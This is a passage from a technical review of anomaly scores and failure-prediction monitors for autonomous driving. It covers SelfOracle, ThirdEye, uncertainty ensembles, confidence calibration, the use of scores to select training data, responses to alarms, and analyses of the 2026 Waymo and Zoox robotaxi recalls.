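ThirdEye computes an attention map, which shows how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly, averaged over several copies of the image with random noise added. In the paper's example, the map highlights the edges of the lane during normal driving but spreads into the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. The researchers tried three ways to turn the map into a score: its average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing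 it. They reported that ThirdEye could predict up to 98% of more than 350 simulated failures, up to three seconds ahead.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared SelfOracle and ThirdEye with two measures of uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of several driving networks trained from different random starting points, and the score is the variance of their steering angles. For example:

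- angles of 1°, 2°, 2°, 2° and 3°: average 2°, variance 0.4
- angles of −8°, 0°, 3°, 5° and 10°: average 2°, variance 35.6

The car would steer 2° in both cases, but the networks' outputs vary far more in the second. The other measure, Monte Carlo dropout, is the variance across many runs of a single network, with randomly chosen units switched off in each run.

The test covered 265 failures of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. Some occurred in extreme weather or darkness and some in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest occurred in sunshine, after the researchers had deliberately made the driving network faulty, for example by training it inadequately. The table averages the results for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

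| Monitor | Recall, extreme conditions | Recall, milder weather | Recall, faulty network | Precision, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |

SelfOracle's low recall for faulty networks supports the objection. Its recall was 41% three seconds before the failure, 49% at two seconds and 82% at one second. One second before the failure, the car was probably drifting towards the edge of the track, where the view no longer resembled normal driving. The score most likely responded to the effects of the fault, which leaves little time to act.

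SelfOracle's recall also depended on the weather. Between one second and three, it fell from 100% to 89% in extreme conditions and from 98% to 62% in milder ones. This fits the suspicion that much of the early warning in the original experiment came from the extreme conditions.

The ensembles have the best overall results, but it is less clear whether they detect a network's own faults. The recordings of faulty driving came from the ThirdEye study, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles and kept only those that could drive safely. The ensembles therefore seem to have scored images recorded while a different, faulty network was driving. If so, they had no more information about the fault than SelfOracle did, and were just more sensitive to the unusual views that the faulty driving produced.

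The researchers also chose each monitor's best settings using the same failures on which they report results, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. An ensemble of five DAVE-2 networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, and ThirdEye was about 100 times slower than the ensembles. But each DAVE-2 network takes up only 4.7 MB, and running five copies of a full driving system would need far more memory and computation.

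### Adjusting a safety prediction on a small car

An anomaly score can adjust another model's confidence instead of raising an alarm. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* with a DonkeyCar, a small physical robot car, on an indoor track about 20 m around.

A safety predictor uses one camera image to estimate the probability that the car will be close enough to the middle of the track at a given moment up to 50 steps ahead. An overhead camera records where the car goes. In normal conditions, the predictor separated safe from unsafe moments with an AUROC of 94.4%. In darkness, this fell to 67.6%, but the predictor remained overconfident.

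A well-calibrated predictor is right about 90% of the time when it gives a confidence of 90%. The researchers measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3.

Two scores from a world model control the correction. The perception score ρ is the average reconstruction error over the last 100 frames. The dynamics score δ combines 12 measurements, including how jerky the steering is and how much the model's forecasts vary under dropout. It does not compare a forecast with what the camera later recorded, so it is not a prediction error. Both scores run from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual), and together they set a "temperature" T:

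T = T₀ × exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

Here T₀ is the temperature for normal driving, and w₁ and w₂ are weights learned from artificially altered data. The software converts the predictor's probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature of 1 leaves a 95% prediction unchanged, while a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.47 and lowers the prediction to 81%.

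The team tested four problems that were not in the calibration data: darkness, blur, random noise in the steering and throttle, and processing delays. They also averaged each prediction over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. The table gives the calibration error.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Control noise | Delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
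| Best earlier method | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Altered copies only | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Copies and dynamics score | 0.225 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| Copies and perception score | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Copies and both scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The full method's average error is 37% lower than that of the best earlier method, but the perception score achieves the same average without the dynamics score. This holds even for control noise and delays, which leave individual images looking normal at first. Mao and colleagues explain that these faults push the car off course until its camera view becomes unusual, as probably happened with SelfOracle and the faulty networks. The dynamics score is also slow to compute, since its dropout runs take 279 of the 525 milliseconds needed to process a frame from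 scratch.

Dividing by a temperature cannot turn a "safe" prediction into an "unsafe" one, because a probability above 50% stays above 50%. A planner would benefit from the correction only if it slowed down when confidence dropped to, say, 80%. If the predictor misses a small obstacle in a clear image, the obstacle may barely raise the reconstruction error, so the predictor's confidence would stay high.

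### From simulators to modern driving systems

Nobody appears to have repeated SelfOracle's experiment on a full-size car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tested on a smaller scale whether simulated failures match real ones. The researchers copied an 11-metre indoor track in a simulator and trained DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur separately for the simulated and physical tracks. They then tested each model with 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, for a total of 285 laps in simulation and 285 with a physical Donkey Car.

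| Outcome | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the lap without leaving the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The simulated and physical results differ more in individual tests than in the totals. With changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, 18 of 45 simulated laps were free of failures, compared with seven of 45 physical ones. In a separate test with adversarial attacks, Chauffeur failed on eight of 12 simulated laps but on none of the 12 physical laps. The separate training may explain some of these differences. But if the failure rate changes this much between a simulator and a toy-sized copy, an alarm's precision in simulation is weak evidence of its precision on a road.

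In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a more realistic driving system. They connected Baidu's full driving system, Apollo, to the CARLA simulator and left Apollo's perception software running, including its errors. Their version of SelfOracle is an autoencoder trained on collision-free driving. It reconstructs the messages that pass between Apollo's modules, such as detected objects and planned paths, instead of camera images. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds.

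| Monitor | Highway, AUROC | Highway, AP | Intersection, AUROC | Intersection, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 50% | 3.8% | 50% | 15.3% |
| Autoencoder | 57.9% | 4.7% | 71.4% | 26.8% |
| Time to collision | 55.8% | 4.2% | 85.7% | 46.1% |
| Monitor trained on labelled collisions | 77.4% | 21.9% | 91.8% | 71.8% |

On the highway, where other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly, reconstruction error was barely better than chance. At the intersection, a simple time-to-collision estimate did better than reconstruction error. Cheng and colleagues argue that a collision can arise from how modules interact even when no single input looks abnormal. The autoencoder also has the same weakness as the box-based methods, because it relies on Apollo's own list of detected objects.

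The same study shows that recall alone can be misleading. At the setting meant to flag 5% of safe frames, the autoencoder raised an alarm at some point in 24 of the 25 highway drives that ended in a collision, a recall of 96%. But it also raised at least one alarm in each of the 50 drives without a collision.

Results from real recordings are no better. Advani and colleagues tested VAD, a modern network that plans a path directly from camera images, on 5,119 frames from nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's over three seconds, or hit a road user that the human avoided. By this definition, 31% of frames were failures. A score for how unusual the image features were had an AUROC of 50.0%, no better than guessing, and one based on VAD's internal bird's-eye view reached 52.6%. A classifier trained on labelled failures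 reached 90.0% using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

The novelty scores use neither reconstruction nor forecasting, so they do not directly replicate SelfOracle. SelfOracle's AUROC of 92.4% also came from drives where artificial weather made the images more unusual and the steering worse at the same time, while the nuScenes test added no such disturbance. In addition, VAD never controlled the car. The recordings follow the human driver's path, so VAD's planning errors could not accumulate and produce the unusual views that probably helped SelfOracle in the simulator.

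## Using the score to select data and to warn the vehicle

An alarm that is usually wrong is useless for braking, but it may still be good enough for sorting video. Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 are worth adding to the training data, and reviewers have time to watch 1,000. If they choose clips at random, they will find about 10 useful ones. If they watch the 1,000 clips with the highest scores and 90% are false alarms, they will still find 100.

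### From recordings to a retrained model

The offline procedure has seven steps:

1. Score every clip.
2. Rank the clips, preferably within groups that share a city, a camera and similar weather, so that one snowy night doesn't fill the top of the list.
3. Remove near-duplicates. If 50 cars pass the same roadworks, they produce 50 similar clips with similar scores. Software can compare the clips' feature vectors and keep one or two.
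4. Have people watch the highest-ranked clips, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many useful clips the score misses.
5. Label the clips worth keeping.
6. Retrain the perception model on a mixture of old and new data.
7. Retest it on rare scenes that were not in the training data, and on ordinary scenes to check that it hasn't become worse at those.

A car could also compute the score on board and upload only the clips that score above a threshold, which would save bandwidth. The car should still upload a few low-scoring clips at random so that engineers can check what the score misses.

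### A score that recognised the dataset

Pavuluri and colleagues tested whether ranking clips by prediction error puts the useful ones first. They kept the V-JEPA 2 encoder frozen and trained a small predictor on unlabelled front-camera clips from nuScenes. The method masks half of the patches in each pair of frames, and the predictor estimates the features of the complete pair from those of the masked pair. The latent error therefore measures how well the model fills in missing parts of the present, not how well it forecasts the future.

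In their first test, they ranked 64 clips, of which 32 were routine nuScenes clips and 32 were worth reviewing. Of the clips worth reviewing, 22 came from two other datasets, Waymo's and BDD100K. The score reached an average precision of 89%, compared with 50% for a random order.

The second test used the same trained model on 83 clips, all from nuScenes, of which 20 were worth reviewing.

| Ranking method | AP | Useful clips in the top 10 |
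|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 24% | 2.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 prediction error | 29% | 3 |
| Distance to the most similar clips | 30% | 2 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 50% | 6 |

Training the predictor on five times as much data did not improve its performance (28%), and an untrained copy did at least as well (30%). Jaiswal's untrained network also performed nearly as well as the trained one.

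The high result in the first test came from the difference between datasets. The score separated nuScenes clips from the others with an AUROC of 96.5%, and it averaged almost four times as high on the others. A score that ranked the 22 clips from outside nuScenes first and ordered the remaining 42 at random would have an AP of about 90%, so recognising the dataset is enough to explain the whole result.

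Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that the training objective is the cause. Camera and colour differences affect every clip, so a predictor lowers its average error most reliably by learning what nuScenes footage looks like in general. Rare, local details contribute little to that average. The classifier's result suggests that the frozen features contain useful information that the prediction error does not capture. But this information seems limited, because the classifier's AUROC was only 66%, compared with 63% for the distance to similar clips and 53% for the prediction error.

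These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 useful clips. On the larger pool of 437 clips used to train the classifier, the prediction error had an AUROC of 62%, which is better than guessing, but only two of its top 10 clips were useful. The study also averaged each clip's features into a single vector, which can hide small objects. It leaves future-frame prediction to later work, so the result does not rule out a score based on forecasts. It shows that a test should take useful and routine clips from the same source. A fleet that records with identical cameras avoids part of the problem, but a new city or season could bring it back, so step 2 ranks within groups.

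### Searching with rules and language models

Waymo used rules and a multimodal language model, rather than prediction errors, to find rare scenes for its 2025 collection. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that search automatic labels of detected objects, their tracks and predicted paths, and the map. The rules look for situations such as cyclists losing control, debris in the car's path and route changes caused by roadworks. The language model, Google's Gemini, searches for particular rare objects.

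In a case study of 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. Three of the 10 clips ranked highest by the V-JEPA 2 score were also useful, but 24% of randomly chosen clips in that test would have been useful. A random choice from Waymo's logs would presumably have found far less, so 30% is a much bigger improvement over chance there. The case study does not estimate how many rare scenes the search missed.

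Rules can find only the cases that someone thought to write down, a limitation that prediction errors are meant to avoid. Rules also depend on the automatic labels, so they may miss an object that the labelling software overlooks. A language model that examines the images directly could find some of these objects.

Training on the rare scenes raised a model's planning score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10, in the one comparison that Xu and colleagues report. The score measures how well the planned paths match paths that people had rated. Giving the model more cameras added another 0.08. Xu and colleagues did not test whether training on the same amount of ordinary driving would have helped as much.

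### Letting people react to the network's mistakes

*A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) selected scenes that led to dangerous situations. Two people shared control of a car in the CARLA simulator. One drove seeing only the colour-coded output of a segmentation network, while the other saw the normal image and braked or steered whenever the situation became dangerous. The system saved the three seconds before each intervention.

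This method can find a perception failure in a scene that looks ordinary. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the first driver keeps going and the second has to brake. But the method needs two drivers. The researchers also stopped the network's training early to make mistakes more common, and the second driver then intervened every 3.34 km on average. A well-trained network would require much more driving per case. The first driver also learned to ignore objects that flickered in and out of view, so some perception errors probably stopped causing interventions.

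The researchers collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, 1,500 frames in total, and used them to replace the same number of frames in the original training set. Because this also increased the number of pedestrians, they built a comparison set with a similar amount of extra pedestrian pixels but none of the collected cases. They fully trained a network on each set and tested it on 21 new dangerous scenes and 21 ordinary ones.

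| Training data | Pedestrian IoU, dangerous scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| With extra pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| With corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Training on corner cases improved pedestrian detection in dangerous scenes by 10.8 points, but adding ordinary pedestrians to the training data gave 8 of those points. The paper plays down the effect of the added pedestrians, although its results show it clearly. The remaining 2.8 points are the better estimate of what selecting dangerous scenes added, and that selection lowered detection in ordinary scenes by 2.1 points compared with adding ordinary pedestrians. The new dangerous scenes used for testing came from the same simulator and procedure as the training cases, so the gain on real roads could be smaller.

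### Weighting mistakes by relevance

Reviewers and engineers still have to decide which failures matter most. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, do this by giving each wrongly labelled pixel a weight w:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of the wrong pixels)

If a class has 80 correct pixels and 20 wrong ones, the ordinary IoU is 80/100, or 80%. If each wrong pixel has a weight of 2, the weighted IoU is 80/120, or 67%. With a weight of 0.5, it is 80/90, or 89%.

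The weight combines five criteria. It rises when:

- many pedestrians or riders are nearby
- the network has low confidence in its label
- the predicted class is unusual for that part of the image
- the car would reach the spot soon
- the mistake could cause serious injury, with a person labelled as road among the worst

To demonstrate the weighting, the researchers changed part of a person's label to road in a segmented street scene. The altered image had an ordinary mIoU of 60.7%, close to the average of 61.5% for a single image in the dataset, so it would not have stood out. Its weighted mIoU was 56.0%. The researchers do not give the weighted value before the change, so part of the gap may come from other mistakes in the image.

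The calculation needs correct labels for every pixel, so it is useful for retesting a model but not for choosing unlabelled clips. For those, engineers can combine a prediction error with a rough estimate of relevance, as Bolte and colleagues do with their row weight. An estimate that relies on detected pedestrians would miss any the detector failed to find, a weakness it would share with their class mask.

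### What a car can do with an alarm

Online, the best response depends on how often the alarm is wrong and on what a mistake costs.

| Response | Benefit if the alarm is right | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down gently | More time to react and a shorter braking distance | A few seconds, and some annoyance behind |
| Widen safety margins | More room around a road user the car has misjudged | Less room on the other side |
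| Ask for remote help | A person can interpret the scene | An operator's time, and possibly a wait |
| Stop | The car goes no further into danger | Injuries from hard braking, or a blocked road |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 40 km/h when an alarm sounds shortens it by 36%. If the alarm is false and the car covers 100 m at the lower speed, it loses only about 1.8 seconds. Even this short delay becomes a nuisance if the alarm sounds every few minutes.

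The number of staff limits remote help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026. If all of them were driving and each raised one false alarm an hour that took a minute to resolve, false alarms would occupy about 75 people at any moment. If each car raised one every 22 seconds, as calculated earlier for SelfOracle at a realistic base rate, remote help would be impractical.

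Sudden braking has already injured people. Shepardson (2025) reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated 258 vehicles from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox after two of them braked unexpectedly. In both cases, a motorcyclist ran into the back of the vehicle and was hurt. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes sprains and whiplash among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the vehicles were often reacting to debris that wasn't there.

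A gentle stop in the wrong place can also be harmful. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power outages in San Francisco in December 2025. Engadget reports that a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. Neither account attributes the stops to an anomaly score, but a score could produce the same result. Sudden snow or a blackout would raise the score in many cars at once, and if each car responded by stopping, they could block streets that emergency vehicles need.

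These drawbacks favour a graded response, in which the car slows when the score is moderately high and stops only if the score stays high or another monitor supports it.

### Comparing two driving systems

A second driving system can provide such a monitor without predicting any sensor data. In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*, Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer (2024) controlled a research car with a modular system, which has separate software for perception, prediction and planning. They ran an end-to-end network in parallel, which uses a single model to plan a path from sensor data. In their design, a large disagreement between the two systems slows the car or, in serious cases, triggers a manoeuvre to bring it to a safe state.

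The steering comparison added the largest sideways distance between the two systems' planned paths to the average distance. For speed, the end-to-end network output one of four levels: no danger, possible braking ahead, braking for a pedestrian, or immediate braking. The alarm sounded if the level became more serious while the modular system did not reduce its target speed.

The speed comparison caught one clear failure on a private test track. A partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road, the modular system did not respond correctly, and the safety driver had to brake. The end-to-end network had detected the danger, so the alarm could have prevented a collision. The steering comparison found no real failures. When the modular system correctly moved out to pass a parked car, the end-to-end network predicted steering that would keep the car in the middle of the lane, and this disagreement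 would have caused a false alarm.

Kaljavesi and colleagues report other false alarms and missed cases but do not count them, so the precision and recall are unknown. The two systems were also less independent than they appear, because they used the same sensors and the end-to-end network was trained partly on object boxes from the modular system's perception. If that perception failed to detect a certain kind of pedestrian, the network may have learned to ignore such pedestrians too.

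Even so, comparing the two systems has an advantage over measuring prediction error, because the comparison concerns what the car should do. Both systems should ignore a fluttering flag, even though it may be hard to predict. If only one of them detects a stationary pedestrian, they will disagree, even though she is easy to predict.

### Smoke, floods and closed lanes

Robotaxi recalls in 2026 provide real failures to try these ideas on. The recall documents do not include prediction errors, so the estimates below of how high those errors would have been are inferences.

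On June 20, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. The filing states that the software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles and released an update in July.

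The prediction error would probably have been high as the vehicle approached the smoke. Smoke moves irregularly, covers much of the image and can hide objects that the model predicts will stay in view. LiDAR may also register smoke as a surface where the model predicts open road. But once thick smoke filled the view, the image would have been an even grey and easy to predict, so the alarm would have had to come at the edge of the smoke. Slowing down there could have helped, though steam from a manhole might trigger the same alarm.

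Stopping would have been a less obvious choice, because a stopped car can block emergency vehicles. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the head of NHTSA had told developers to stop their cars from interfering with emergency services, such as by blocking ambulances or driving into emergency scenes.

On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. According to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, where another Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water 16 days earlier. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding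 on faster roads.

Ripples, reflections and heavy rain might well have produced a high pixel-based prediction error. But the rain would have raised the error for the whole journey, making the flood harder to distinguish. Calm water would have been easier to predict, and a model that ignores fine texture might have treated it as wet road. Even a high score may not have mattered much, because the car had already detected the hazard and chosen the mildest response, and an alarm that only prompted it to slow down would have changed nothing.

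NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs six times in April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones of a closed freeway lane on one day in May. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

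The prediction error would probably have been low in this case. Cones and signs are stationary, and an empty closed lane is easier to predict than one with traffic. Workers and machines might have raised the score, but only once the car was near them. Comparing the car's plans with those of a second driving system looks more promising, since a network that had learned from human drivers would probably have planned to stay in the open lane. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as it neared the merge. That may mean the car's plans were unstable, which a monitor could check without predicting images.

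Waymo updated the software in June so that its cars would recognise construction zones better, slow down when they might be in one and use remote help more often. But Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. The last three came three days after Waymo had restricted where its cars drove so that they would encounter fewer closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on a fix.

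Waymo's published mining rules from 2025 already included flooded roads and road closures. The rules don't show which scenes its robotaxis trained on, but they suggest that the company had already thought to look for these hazards. A novelty score would therefore have added little there.

Waymo issued another recall in November over a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car needed to remember those directions while it couldn't see the officer. People often disappear behind vehicles in ordinary driving, so the blocked view probably would not have raised the prediction error much either.
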